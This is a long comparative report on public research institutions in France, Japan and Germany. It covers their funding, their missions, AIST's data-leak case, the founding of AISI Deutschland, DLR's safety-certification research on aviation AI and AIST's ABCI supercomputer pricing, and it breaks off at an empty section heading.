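The evaluation behind these judgements covered 2019 to 2023, and the committee visited CEA's headquarters in March 2025, so CEA may have become much less cautious since then. Its division of labour with Inria is likely to last longer, because it is built into the programme agencies and the expertise of each body's staff.

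### AIST's standing tasks and its work with companies

Much of AIST's mission research is public, unlike CEA's. Companies need access to its measurement standards, and a geological survey helps more people if everyone can read it. After the January 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake, AIST carried out emergency surveys and quickly released its findings. AIST's staff can therefore serve the government and publish at the same time.

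Unlike nuclear testing, these tasks have no end, because instruments always need checking and Japan will go on having earthquakes and eruptions. AIST has therefore not had to find a new purpose for its geologists. The pressure to change has come mainly from the industry ministry, which wants AIST's research to do more for Japanese companies. For the period from April 2025, the minister gave AIST the mission of continuing to create innovations that help solve social problems and make Japanese industry more competitive.

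AIST created a company, AIST Solutions, in 2023 to bring its research to market. AIST's president, Ishimura Kazuhiko, writes in the institute's annual report that AIST had lacked marketing skills. The company looks for businesses that could use AIST's research, arranges large joint projects with them and supports start-ups. AIST wants to reinvest profits from the new products and businesses in research. According to AIST, some large projects have already begun, and the company has made it faster to turn research into products. This is AIST's assessment of its own company, and two years is a short time to judge it.

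CEA dealt with the same problem without a separate sales company. In 2021 its management asked the technological research directorate, which already had teams for working with industry, to serve the other directorates as well. This keeps the sales staff close to the scientists. AIST's sales company should make it easier to hire people from business, but it also puts a second organisation between researchers and the companies that want to work with them.

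In April 2025 AIST also reorganised its research. It chose three social problems to work on over the seven years to 2032, identified the technology each would need, and set up seven "integrated research centres" to develop it. The centres bring together researchers from different disciplines and report directly to AIST's research strategy headquarters. This should let AIST start new subjects without closing its older departments. But researchers may have to choose between a centre's goals and a department's long-term work, especially where both need the same few specialists.

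Ishimura acknowledges that AIST still has a long way to go in the quality and scale of its results. To recruit enough researchers, it has begun to hire many more people with only a master's degree. It pays their fees if they study for a doctorate and counts the study as part of their job. This is a slow way to enter a new field, but it makes AIST less dependent on recruits who already have the right training.

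### The data leak at AIST

In June 2023 Tokyo police arrested a senior AIST researcher on suspicion of emailing data to a company in China five years earlier. The data concerned fluorine compounds, which have many industrial uses. Prosecutors charged him under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which protects trade secrets, and AIST dismissed him. In February 2025 the Tokyo District Court convicted him and gave him a suspended prison sentence and a fine.

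The case involved industrial research rather than defence secrets, so separate military sites like CEA's would probably not have prevented it. The researcher worked with the data as part of his job, so nobody needed to break into a building or a computer. The arrest came five years after the email, which suggests that such leaks are hard to notice.

AIST has tightened its information security, and now manages technical data more carefully and gives its staff more training in research ethics. In July 2025, its new division for research security and integrity also took on risk management and became the Research Integrity and Compliance Division. One office now handles risks that may come from the same person or project, such as an undeclared link to a company and a careless transfer of data. It is too early to tell whether this works, since a year without known leaks could still include undetected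 ones.

AIST cannot solve the problem by closing itself off. Thousands of visitors already work there, and Ishimura wants more joint research with foreign partners while also protecting Japan's economic security. Each new partner brings knowledge but also creates another way for data to leave. CEA faces the same difficulty on its civil side, where it works with some large American technology companies on microelectronics.

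### Renewal and loss of focus

In 2009 AERES questioned whether CEA's activities still belonged together. Other French research bodies had one main mission or two closely related ones. CEA had several of national importance, with different timescales, customers and funding. A warhead programme has one customer and lasts for decades, while a chip company may want an answer within months. The evaluators thought that only good results, and managers able to balance the missions, could justify such a range.

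The results since then mostly support CEA's range of work. Hcéres called CEA's record remarkable and found that scientists from different directorates now worked together more. CEA has also got better at starting new subjects. In 2009 it set aside too little money for risky ideas, but it now selects about sixty small exploratory projects a year and funds 125 new doctoral contracts to refresh its science.

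CEA has done best where a new field grew out of skills it already had, as in microelectronics, and has had more difficulty where another institute was already established. In software it is well behind Inria, and in health it produces a small share of French papers, despite its powerful brain scanners. In renewable energy it overlapped with IFP Énergies nouvelles, which was expanding from oil and gas. Relations between the two were difficult for years but have improved considerably. Hcéres observed that CEA was very good at positioning itself on subjects it could lead, but needed to take more care where others led or shared the lead.

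Despite this pattern, governments may sometimes be right to order an establishment into a new field. CEA began working on solar cells and batteries partly because the government ordered it to, and it now has close industrial partners in both. Its skills in materials and electronics probably helped. An order seems more likely to succeed when the establishment already knows some of what it needs.

Some people also thought CEA was withdrawing from nuclear power, because it had expanded its work on renewables, the state had cancelled its prototype reactor Astrid in 2019, and CEA's new strategy referred to energy in general. In 2022, three years after the cancellation, the president of the Republic announced plans for new reactors, and France needed nuclear engineers again. Hcéres asked CEA to make its commitment to nuclear power clear and to prepare an ambitious training plan quickly. CEA still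 produces about a third of French papers on nuclear fission, so it has kept much of its knowledge of the field.

AIST's older tasks are legal duties, so it cannot drop them to make room for AI or quantum computing. But the law does not specify how many geologists AIST must employ, so the geological survey could still shrink if the new centres took the best people and most of the new money.

Old missions also go on costing money after the work has ended. CEA has run most of France's nuclear research facilities, and many of them have now closed. Dismantling them and dealing with their old waste is slow and often harder than planned, and the state has sometimes wanted to postpone the work when budgets were tight. CEA has to pay for this cleanup while also funding its newer fields of research. Hcéres warned that the cleanup, the cost of large facilities and falling income from industry were putting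 pressure on CEA's finances. Part of the fall in industry income followed a tax change in January 2022, when companies lost the right to count research they commissioned from public laboratories twice towards a tax credit.

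## Who does what in German public research

CEA does basic physics, contract research for chip companies and work on nuclear warheads in one establishment. Germany has no nuclear weapons, and it divides the rest of this range among several organisations. The federal government and the states jointly fund four large ones: Helmholtz, the Max Planck Society, the Fraunhofer Society and the Leibniz Association. Keller puts their combined staff in 2024 at 100,417 full-time equivalents, including 55,353 scientists. Their budgets total about €14.7 billion, roughly a tenth of all German spending on research and development, including spending by companies. Ministries also have their own research agencies.

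### Four organisations

The Max Planck Society does basic research in 85 institutes. It appoints outstanding scientists as directors and lets them choose their subjects. When a director retires, the society can close the department or give it to someone in a different field. According to *Das deutsche Forschungs- und Innovationssystem* (Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation, 2026), basic funding made up 82% of the society's money in 2024 and third-party funding about 12%. Directors therefore rarely need a client's approval for their plans.

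The federal government and the states are supposed to share Max Planck's basic funding equally. But in 2020 the federal share was 57%, according to the federal research ministry (BMFTR), mainly because the federal government had paid for all growth since 2016.

Helmholtz works on long-term goals agreed with the governments and runs equipment too large for a university. Basic funding supplied about 64% of its 2024 budget and third-party funding about 36%.

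Leibniz is the hardest to describe, because its 96 institutes have no common task. They range from economic research institutes to museums, such as the Deutsches Museum in Munich. Many were on the "Blue List" of institutes that the federal government and the states agreed in the 1970s to fund together because their work mattered beyond one state. Each institute is legally separate, but all undergo outside evaluation, and an institute with a bad result can lose its joint funding. The association also runs a funding competition, which Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* covers alongside the evaluations.

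Fraunhofer does applied research, much of it on contract for companies and ministries. It has 75 institutes, and about 31,900 people worked for it in Germany in 2024.

### How Fraunhofer's public money depends on contracts

Under the Fraunhofer model, no more than a third of the society's budget comes from basic funding. Fraunhofer's *Finances* puts its contract research in 2025 at €3.2 billion. Companies paid €966 million of this, including €198 million in licence fees, and publicly funded projects brought in €1,254 million. That leaves about €1 billion of basic funding.

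Suppose the limit of one third applied strictly to a single institute. With €20 million in outside income, the institute could receive up to €10 million in basic funding. If its outside income fell to €16 million, it could receive at most €8 million. Losing €4 million in contracts would therefore cost it €6 million in total.

For Fraunhofer as a whole, basic funding is less closely tied to contract income. Under their pact, the governments aim to raise basic funding by 3% a year, whether or not Fraunhofer's contracts grow. Contract income matters more when Fraunhofer divides the money among its institutes. It has long given each institute a fixed part and tied much of the rest to what the institute earns, especially from companies. The reward has traditionally been highest for institutes that earn a moderate share of their budget from industry. This gives institutes that earn very little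 from industry a reason to find more clients, while those that already get most of their budget from company contracts gain less from adding another.

If the bonus were 40 cents for every euro, an institute that won an extra €1 million from companies would get another €400,000 in basic funding. It could spend this on research that no client has ordered yet but that might bring in contracts in five years.

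The formula suits subjects with many paying customers. It is less suited to testing AI models for a ministry, because the ministry's money would count as public project income. An institute director who wanted more basic funding would do better to seek a contract from an industrial client, such as a car manufacturer. An AI developer would also count as an industrial client, so the formula could reward an institute for working for the companies whose models it tests.

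The state has paid for some of the work it wants Fraunhofer to do permanently with money outside Fraunhofer's regular basic funding. Seven Fraunhofer institutes received basic funding from the defence ministry in 2025. Fraunhofer spent €162 million on defence research that year, with €93 million coming from the ministry's basic funding and €69 million from project funding. ATHENE, a national centre for applied cybersecurity that two Fraunhofer institutes run with three universities, received €26 million from the federal research ministry and the state of Hesse. A government could presumably fund a permanent AI testing group in the same way.

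### Research inside the ministries

Departmental research is work that a ministry needs for its own tasks, such as testing products, approving them or writing technical rules. Each federal ministry is responsible for research in its own field. It can use its own agencies, work continuously with an outside institute or commission a single study. The Wissenschaftsrat routinely evaluates the agencies' research.

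The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute, belongs to the economics ministry. It maintains the national measurement standards, does research to improve them, and develops methods that others use for enforcement. When a shop's scales are wrong, for example, the verification office of the state concerned deals with the shop, so PTB does not have to.

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is better described as a security authority that does some research than as a departmental research institute. It belongs to the interior ministry, and many of its teams study AI, from systems that recognise traffic signs to neural networks in general. BSI, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies (TÜV) and a Fraunhofer institute hold a yearly workshop on how to audit AI systems. This work is departmental research, but BSI also defends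 government networks, certifies products and enforces security law, and its research mostly supports these duties.

| | Budget | Basic funding, federal to state | Third-party funding | Who chooses the topics | Who owns inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck | €2.6 billion (2024) | 50:50 | About 12% (2024) | Each director | The society |
| Fraunhofer | €3.6 billion (2025) | 90:10 | 71% of contract research, including 31% from industry (2025) | Institutes, depending on what clients will pay for | The society, which usually licenses them to clients |
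| Helmholtz | €6.2 billion (2024) | 90:10 | About 36% (2024) | Centres, within reviewed programmes | The centre |
| Leibniz | €2.3 billion (2024) | 50:50 | About 28% (2024) | Each institute, within its purpose | The institute |
| PTB and BSI | Part of the federal budget | Federal government only | Some fees and project money | The law and the ministry, with some choice for PTB's scientists | The federal government |

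The Fraunhofer budget and contract figures come from Fraunhofer. The 2024 figures and the funding splits come from Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation. Third-party funding includes competitive research grants, so it overstates how much the other organisations earn from contracts. Fraunhofer's 90:10 split does not apply to special funding for buildings, which the federal government and the states share equally.

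The last column follows from German law on employees' inventions, which lets an employer claim what its staff invent in their work. Max Planck and Fraunhofer are each a single legal person, so each society owns the inventions. At Helmholtz and Leibniz, the separate centres and institutes are the employers. A research contract can give a client more rights.

### Who would test a frontier model?

All four organisations work on AI, as does the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which belongs to none of them. Founded in 1988, DFKI is a non-profit limited company that relies mainly on project funding, and its shareholders have included Google and Microsoft. This brings it close to industry, but it would be awkward if DFKI had to evaluate Google's models.

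Project funding also gives the federal government less control. In its notes to the 2026 pay bill, the government explains that when it gives an institute only project grants, it lacks the say in the supervisory body that comes with permanent funding.

AISI Deutschland, the new AI Safety and Security Institute, would evaluate a new frontier model if a developer released one today. On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council decided to create the institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it consists for now of a "nucleus" drawn from two authorities. BSI covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, covers safety. The digital and interior ministries set up the institute together, according to Berlin's business promotion site, Invest in Berlin. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung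 gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute should also examine laws for emergencies.

The federal government thus passed over all four research organisations and DFKI, at least for the first phase, probably because a minister can instruct an authority at once. No ministry can order a Max Planck director to test a model. Fraunhofer or DFKI would do it under a contract, but somebody would first have to write the contract and find the money. The Helmholtz centre for information security, CISPA, has suitable researchers, but ministries influence its work mainly through seven-year programmes.

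Earlier in the year, Anthropic had delayed the release of its model Mythos because the model could find weaknesses in operating systems. BSI had led the German government's work on AI security until then, yet Germany at first had no access to the model, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. CERTAIN, a research centre with links to DFKI, notes in *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to take part in the release. The digital industry association Bitkom argued in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the federal government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models can do. Germany had plenty of AI researchers, but nobody had the job of examining such a model for the government, and no developer had agreed to such an examination.

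The new arrangement settles who has the job but may make it harder to get access to developers' information. The Federal Network Agency is central to Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and BSI has enforcement powers of its own. Pralle and colleagues point out that developers might hesitate to share information voluntarily, because the Network Agency could use it to ask the European Commission to take action. They suggest that the institute give the two authorities only general findings about risks, but this will be difficult while the institute is made up of those authorities' staff. BSI has stressed that the institute will not regulate anyone, which should help, but developers have to trust that this won't change.

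PTB would have avoided part of this problem because it already develops tests without policing the firms that use them. But it has less experience with attacks on computer systems, which the government evidently cared about most.

The institute is due to grow in a second phase, and its permanent legal form and location are still undecided. Saarland wants it in Saarbrücken, which has DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck institutes and branch offices of both authorities. Researchers from DFKI, CISPA and two universities have also drawn up a concept for a German institute. One of them, Kevin Baum, warned against "another centre" that would add to the fragmentation and prefers a "roof" that connects authorities, researchers, industry and AI developers. A roof organisation would use existing expertise, but if it had few staff of its own, it would depend on other bodies to lend it people at short notice.

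### Is the division worth keeping?

The best argument for the division is that it protects basic research from more urgent demands. A ministry with a crisis cannot easily take money from a Max Planck department, because the money belongs to a separate organisation that the states help to fund. CEA's basic researchers have no such protection from the establishment's other needs. Max Planck also ranks third in the world in the Nature Index, which counts papers in leading scientific journals, and second in winning European Research Council grants. About 60% of its scientists come from abroad. Generous funding and the choice of directors may explain this success as much as the division does.

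Clear roles also help outsiders. A company with a technical problem knows that Fraunhofer wants its business. According to a July 2025 draft of the federal technology strategy, published by Table.Briefings as *Hightech Agenda Deutschland* (2025), joint strategies with a clear division of roles should make research more efficient. Apparently, both the division of roles and efficiency had room for improvement.

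The main argument against this division of roles is that it can leave new subjects uncovered. This happened to computing for twenty years at Helmholtz, which had no research field for information until 2021. Testing frontier models was a more serious gap, because no organisation's existing role included it.

The institutions' work also overlaps a lot. Fraunhofer treats AI as a strategic field, all three programmes in Helmholtz's Information field involve it, and DFKI and the five university-based AI centres work on it too. This overlap is mostly harmless in research, where rival groups can catch one another's mistakes. It becomes a problem when the institutions compete for the same few specialists, or when each can assume that another will take on an unattractive public task.

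Coordination is slow for reasons beyond science. For the 2026 changes to the agreement between the federal government and the states to take full effect, eight further agreements need matching changes, according to a cabinet paper from Rathaus Bremen (2026). These include separate agreements for Max Planck, Fraunhofer and Leibniz, and two on university funding. Participants at a research summit in November 2025 complained more generally that outdated conflicts of interest were holding up reform (Forschungsgipfel, *Zeit zu handeln*, 2025).

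Researchers have become better at working across institutional boundaries. By the time of the Wissenschaftsrat's 2015 review, the Helmholtz centres were publishing more together. Leibniz institutes and universities had 581 joint professorships in 2024, up from 311 in 2015. The governments have also made exceptions for subjects that did not fit the rules. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics needs large fusion machines, so it can receive extra money under the same rule as a Helmholtz centre, without the consent of every state, according to a paper published by the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landtag NRW).

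These links help once someone has decided what to work on, but ministers must still decide who takes on a new task for the state. Germany endorsed an international statement supporting AI safety institutes in May 2024, at a meeting in Seoul, and ministers then took more than two years to decide who would do AI testing. The division of research was probably only one cause of the delay, since the government could have given BSI the task at any time.

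## The German Aerospace Center's Institute for AI Safety and Security

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) had run its Institute for AI Safety and Security for more than five years when the federal government decided in June 2026 to create AISI Deutschland. AISI Deutschland is meant to evaluate frontier models, while DLR's institute mostly studies how to show that an AI component in an aircraft, a car or an energy system is reliable and hard to attack.

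### From a decision to a working institute

DLR's senate, its supervisory body, decided on 3 December 2020 to set up the institute. According to DLR (2020), the decision still depended on a Bundestag ruling, presumably because the institute needed federal money. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* notes that the federal AI strategy names the expansion of this research at DLR.

DLR chose the institute's founding director from its own staff. The computer scientist Frank Köster had worked at its Institute of Transportation Systems since 2007 and was already a professor in Oldenburg, so DLR did not have to wait for a university to appoint him. *Frank Köster appointed Professor of AI Safety and Security* (Schab, 2026) reports that he moved to a new chair at Ruhr University Bochum in December 2025. This joint appointment follows the "Jülich model", in which the university releases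 the professor to work at the research centre.

DLR's website now names Michael Felderer as the institute's acting director. His appointment as director of DLR's Institute of Software Technology in January 2023 was more typical. He succeeded a director who had retired, and the post came with a professorship in Cologne, according to DLR's *New director for the Institute of Software Technology, Professor Dr. Michael Felderer* (2023).

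| Date | Step | Time since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2020 | DLR's senate decides to set up the institute | – |
| 2021 | Two publications | Up to 1 year |
| 22 November 2022 | Official opening | Almost 2 years |
| 2023 | More than 40 publications | 2 to 3 years |
| 2024 and 2025 | More than 120 publications | 3 to 5 years |
| December 2025 | Köster's chair in Bochum | 5 years |

The publication counts come from DLR's *Einträge mit Themengebiet "Institut für KI-Sicherheit"*, a list from April 2026 that includes theses, talks and software. They suggest the institute needed about two years to open and about three to produce research at a steady rate.

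DLR built the institute partly from AI work it was already doing, so a centre that started from nothing would probably take longer. The decision also came four weeks before the current seven-year Helmholtz funding period began, so it does not show how quickly a centre could set up an institute partway through one.

### Staff, sites and money

The institute's German name is *Institut für KI-Sicherheit*, and *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. The Ulm site concentrates on safety, which here means that a system works without dangerous errors. The site in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, concentrates on security, or protection against attack.

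When the institute opened, DLR planned for it to have up to 75 employees in Ulm and 45 in Sankt Augustin (DLR, 2022). DLR does not appear to publish the institute's current headcount, so it is unclear whether or when it reached that total of 120. Felderer's software institute had around 140 employees in early 2023, so the planned size was fairly ordinary.

The institute has four scientific departments, which work on AI engineering, algorithms, data infrastructure, and the computing systems that AI runs on, including quantum computers. DLR sometimes counts five departments, apparently because it includes the unit for business development and strategy.

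DLR does not appear to publish a separate budget for the institute either. The institute is not a separate legal entity, so its basic funding is part of DLR's, which the federal government and the states provide in the usual 90:10 ratio. Helmholtz as a whole spends about €135,000 a year per employee, and at that rate 120 people would cost roughly €16 million a year.

The institute also coordinates Gaia-X 4 Future Mobility, a group of projects in which more than 80 companies and research bodies develop ways to share transport data. In one demonstration, an algorithm analysed data inside a car, and only the results left the vehicle. A similar arrangement might let outsiders test a company's AI model without receiving its weights.

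New staff get ordinary public-sector terms. DLR's *Scientific employee (f/m/x)* advertises a post starting in May 2026 for research on protecting AI-based robots from cyberattacks. The post is paid on the federal scale and comes with a two-year contract that DLR may extend.

### Defining where a system has to work

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, expects developers to define an AI component's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it should work safely. They then have to show that their tests cover the whole domain. For a collision warning system, the domain can be defined by upper and lower limits on a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft.

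Experts usually write this definition early in a project, but it is difficult when conditions affect one another, as weather and landing speed do. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded situations instead. Each recorded situation *i* gives a new situation *x* a score α_i(x) between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are. The method combines the scores as follows:

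α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If two records give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and all others give zero, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new situation belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a set threshold. Developers can also supply examples that lie outside the domain, and the method then shrinks the influence of nearby records until those examples score below the threshold. The same data and settings always produce the same domain, which should make the result easier for a regulator to check, although someone still has to decide which examples lie outside the domain.

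### A neural network with a list of its mistakes

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Its planned successor, ACAS X, uses a table that scores each possible manoeuvre in each situation, and recommends the one with the highest score. Even a reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have half a gigabyte. A neural network can compress the table, but it makes mistakes, and in the worst case could steer an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

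In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues combine the network with a list of its mistakes. They train the network on the table, run it on every situation the table contains, and store each situation it gets wrong along with the correct answer. In flight, the system searches this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

They tried this on two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X:

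| | Turning left or right | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Correct without the list | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Situations on the list | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

Both systems would fit on a current flight computer. The list takes up 99% of the space in the climbing and descending system, and more compact storage could reduce the total to about 20 megabytes. Each answer takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second.

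Another group had published the idea in 2021. Christensen and colleagues added a systematic comparison of network designs and released their code and trained networks so others can repeat the work. Small networks with three to five hidden layers gave the best results.

The guarantee covers only the exact situations in the table, and the system rounds everything else to the nearest of these. It also ensures only that the system agrees with the table, so any bad advice in the table would remain. The simplified turning system assumes both aircraft fly at one fixed speed. A realistic version would have around 1.2 billion situations for each network instead of about 54,000, so it would need much more memory.

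### Measuring what the tests cover

Most systems are too complex for developers to check every situation, so they need to know what their tests have missed. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the domain of the climbing and descending system into 192,000 cells, using 100 ranges of relative altitude, 32 of vertical speed and 60 of time.

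They then remove cells that cannot plausibly lead to a collision. If the other aircraft flies level and will pass in ten seconds, an aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute can change its altitude by at most 533 feet in that time. If a near-collision means coming within 100 feet vertically, they can exclude aircraft more than 633 feet above or below. Applying limits like this and excluding aircraft that are moving apart leaves 76,416 cells.

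Earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.6%. A low figure was likely because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the domain, but it still shows that a large amount of test data can leave most situations untested. The method lists the missing cells, which developers can turn into new tests. However, a cell counts as covered after a single test, even if the system gave poor advice.

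Tests should also include different situations in realistic proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P × log(P / Q)

P is the expected share of cases in each range, and Q is the actual share. D is zero if the two match in every range. If developers expect half of the cases in each of two ranges but find 90% in one and 10% in the other, D is about 0.51. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating a D of 0.5 or more as a failure.

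The simulated altitudes spanned 93% of the permitted range but lay mostly within 500 feet of the other aircraft, which gave a D of 1.04. Yet the same data counted as "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The expected shares came from expert judgement, and the researchers proposed the pass marks themselves. A regulator would have to settle both before a developer could rely on the result.

### Why frontier models need different tests

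A safety net works only if developers can list every possible input and know the right answer to each. Developers can do neither for a general-purpose language model. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten pieces, and no table of correct answers exists to check its responses against.

The aims also differ. A developer certifying a component has to show that it reliably does its intended job, while people who test frontier models look for abilities that nobody intended, such as helping someone build a weapon. One success shows that a model has the ability, but a failure is much less conclusive, because a more skilled user might still get the model to do it.

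The industry association Bitkom wants AISI Deutschland to study how to reduce critical risks from misuse of advanced AI and loss of control over it, and to build on the testing done by its British and American counterparts. DLR's institute would need different specialists and much more computing power for this work. It trained the networks for both collision systems in about two weeks on a single workstation.

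Some of the institute's skills would still be useful for testing frontier models. Staff who are used to measuring test coverage might insist that a report on a model state which languages, topics and types of attack the tests left out. The institute's researchers also have experience of attacking AI systems, and in 2025 they published attacks on traffic-sign recognition software and on speech recognition for ships' radio.

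### Work on language models

The institute opened eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About eight of the 204 titles on its publication list concern language models, and the earliest of these date from 2024. Most are about using the models:

- A 2025 paper and a 2026 software release deal with a language interface for air traffic control. The paper uses a language model to connect controllers with software that keeps flights apart.
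- Another 2025 project controls which data people can obtain when they query a database through a language model.
- A master's thesis from 2024 covers ways to align a language model while it is running. This is the closest to frontier AI safety.

Judging by the titles, none of the publications is about testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities. Many are about quantum computing or physics, and one is about double stars. Some of the institute's researchers evidently kept working on their earlier subjects, which is a drawback of building a new institute from existing groups.

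Interest in language models extends beyond the institute. DLR's *LLM Workshop in Ulm* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees from across DLR met there for three days in March. They discussed research and everyday use, as well as copyright, cybersecurity and data protection. They might help staff a team for frontier models, but most would probably have to learn how to test such models.

### No formal role in regulation

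DLR's institute does not appear to have any formal role in German or European AI regulation. It can study how to certify an AI component for an aircraft but cannot issue the certificate. Its influence comes from showing developers and regulators what evidence can be produced. Christensen and colleagues, for example, match their safety nets to EASA's objectives one by one.

Such work is timely because the rules are not finished. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) notes that EASA is still developing its guidelines. The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify AI in aircraft with confidence.

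The institute has been less visible in the debate about frontier models. None of the seven researchers whom CERTAIN credits with writing the concept for a German AI safety institute is from DLR.

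## AIST's Artificial Intelligence Research Center and the ABCI supercomputer

DLR's institute trained its collision-avoidance networks on a single workstation, whereas AIST has run a supercomputer for AI, the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), since 2018. AIST also rents ABCI to universities, companies and other public bodies. The machine's history shows what it costs a state to own AI computing and what the state can expect in return.

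### A centre with borrowed professors

AIST opened its Artificial Intelligence Research Center in May 2015. Its founding director, Tsujii Junichi, says in *AI Collaborating with Humans in the Real World* that it was meant to be the largest in Japan. Tsujii, a specialist in language processing, was also a professor at the University of Manchester and had worked for Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

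In a talk in March 2017, Tsujii said the centre was meant to bring together data, money and researchers, which in Japan were scattered among many organisations, whereas the American technology giants each had all three in-house. NEDO, the industry ministry's funding agency, commissioned the centre's main research project for 2015 to 2019.

Tsujii recalls in an article for Japio, a patent information organisation, that the education ministry set up its own AI centre at RIKEN in 2016, and the communications ministry set one up at its research institute, NICT, in 2017. Within two years Japan had three national AI centres, each under a different ministry, and the government needed a way to coordinate them.

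The centre advertised abroad from the start. AIST (2015) sent a recruitment notice in English to an academic mailing list, promoting Tokyo's "modern urban lifestyle" and asking applicants for three referees, no more than three publications and a one-page research plan.

AIST filled other posts through joint appointments, which let a person work for AIST and keep a job elsewhere. AIST's *Visiting Researchers* lists joint fellows from Osaka and Kyoto universities and from CADDi, a private company. Some joint appointees have run laboratories. AIST (2017) describes a joint laboratory with the electronics company NEC, opened in June 2016, whose head came from Osaka University and whose deputies included people from NEC and the University of Tokyo. The laboratory combined machine learning with simulation to support decisions for which little data exists. Joint appointments give the centre more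 specialists than it could hire itself, but their other employers may need them at the same time.

The centre belongs to AIST's Department of Information Technology and Human Factors, where Tsujii is now a fellow. It is therefore a step further from AIST's leadership than the seven integrated research centres of 2025. AIST's quantum computing centre also works on AI and has its own large machine, ABCI-Q, with 2,020 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

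### Three generations of ABCI

AIST built a prototype with 400 GPUs in 2017. The full machine began operating in August 2018 in a new data centre at Kashiwa, near Tokyo.

| | ABCI 1.0 | ABCI 2.0 (added to 1.0) | ABCI 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2018 | May 2021 | January 2025 |
| Nvidia GPUs | 4,352 V100 | 960 A100 | 6,128 H200 |
| Peak speed for AI | 0.55 exaflops | 0.30 exaflops | 6.22 exaflops |
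| Cost | Part of a larger building programme | ¥2.0 billion budgeted | ¥36 billion |
| Source of money | Supplementary budget | Supplementary budget | Economic security fund |

An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, measured here using the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. The processor counts and speeds come from *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024). The new machine is about seven times as fast as the two older parts combined.

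ABCI 1.0 ranked fifth in the world in June 2018 on the TOP500 list, which uses high-precision arithmetic. ABCI 3.0 ranked 15th on that list in June 2025. It ranked fourth on a test closer to AI work, according to the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026). Even so, Japan had to spend far more than before to stay near the top.

### Who gets time, and at what price

AIST owns ABCI, and its subsidiary AIST Solutions sells the computing time. Organisations buy points and spend them on nodes, which in ABCI 3.0 are servers with eight GPUs each. When the machine opened, a point cost ¥220 and a node cost 7.5 points an hour, or ¥1,650 (about ¥206 per GPU), according to ABCI's price list. Reserving a node cost more, at 270 points (¥59,400) a day.

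At these prices, a yen bought about twice as much computing on ABCI 3.0 as it had on ABCI 1.0. In the year to March 2024, an ABCI 1.0 node cost ¥220 an hour and had a sixteenth of the speed of an ABCI 3.0 node.

All users paid this rate at first. Since April 2025 it has been a discounted rate for "development acceleration use", and small companies no longer qualify automatically. To qualify, a user must be a public or non-profit body in Japan, or have public research money for the project. ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use* also requires users to let AIST publish their names, their subject and a yearly report on the results.

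Public bodies can get the discount for evaluating advanced AI, but the publication rule suits an open benchmark much better than a confidential test of a company's unreleased model. For the confidential test, a government tester would have to pay the standard price or negotiate an exception.

AIST has also reserved ABCI time for building language models, in two rounds of support in 2023, and for large generative AI, in one round in 2024. Selected teams got a large part of the machine at once, which is seldom possible through ordinary job queues. ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026) offers a further 15% discount in the year to March 2027 for frontier AI projects that reserve at least 32 nodes for at least 90 days. At ¥220 a point, the smallest such booking would cost about ¥145 million.

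Low prices have attracted more users than the machine can serve. In August 2025, seven months after ABCI 3.0 opened, its operators limited new groups to 2,000 points, enough to reserve one node for about a week (ABCI 2025). They attributed the unexpected demand mainly to the public sector and directed users to Japanese commercial clouds. A few weeks later they stopped selling points for the year. In 2026 they admitted only existing users at first, and they again ended sales early, on 30 October (ABCI 2026).

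AIST chose to ration computing time rather than raise the price, which would have shortened the queue but favoured users with the biggest grants. Rationing is hard on companies, which need to know months ahead how much computing they will have. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a paper on a privately run Japanese AI machine, gives this uncertainty as a reason for companies to have dedicated machines.

### How long a training run takes

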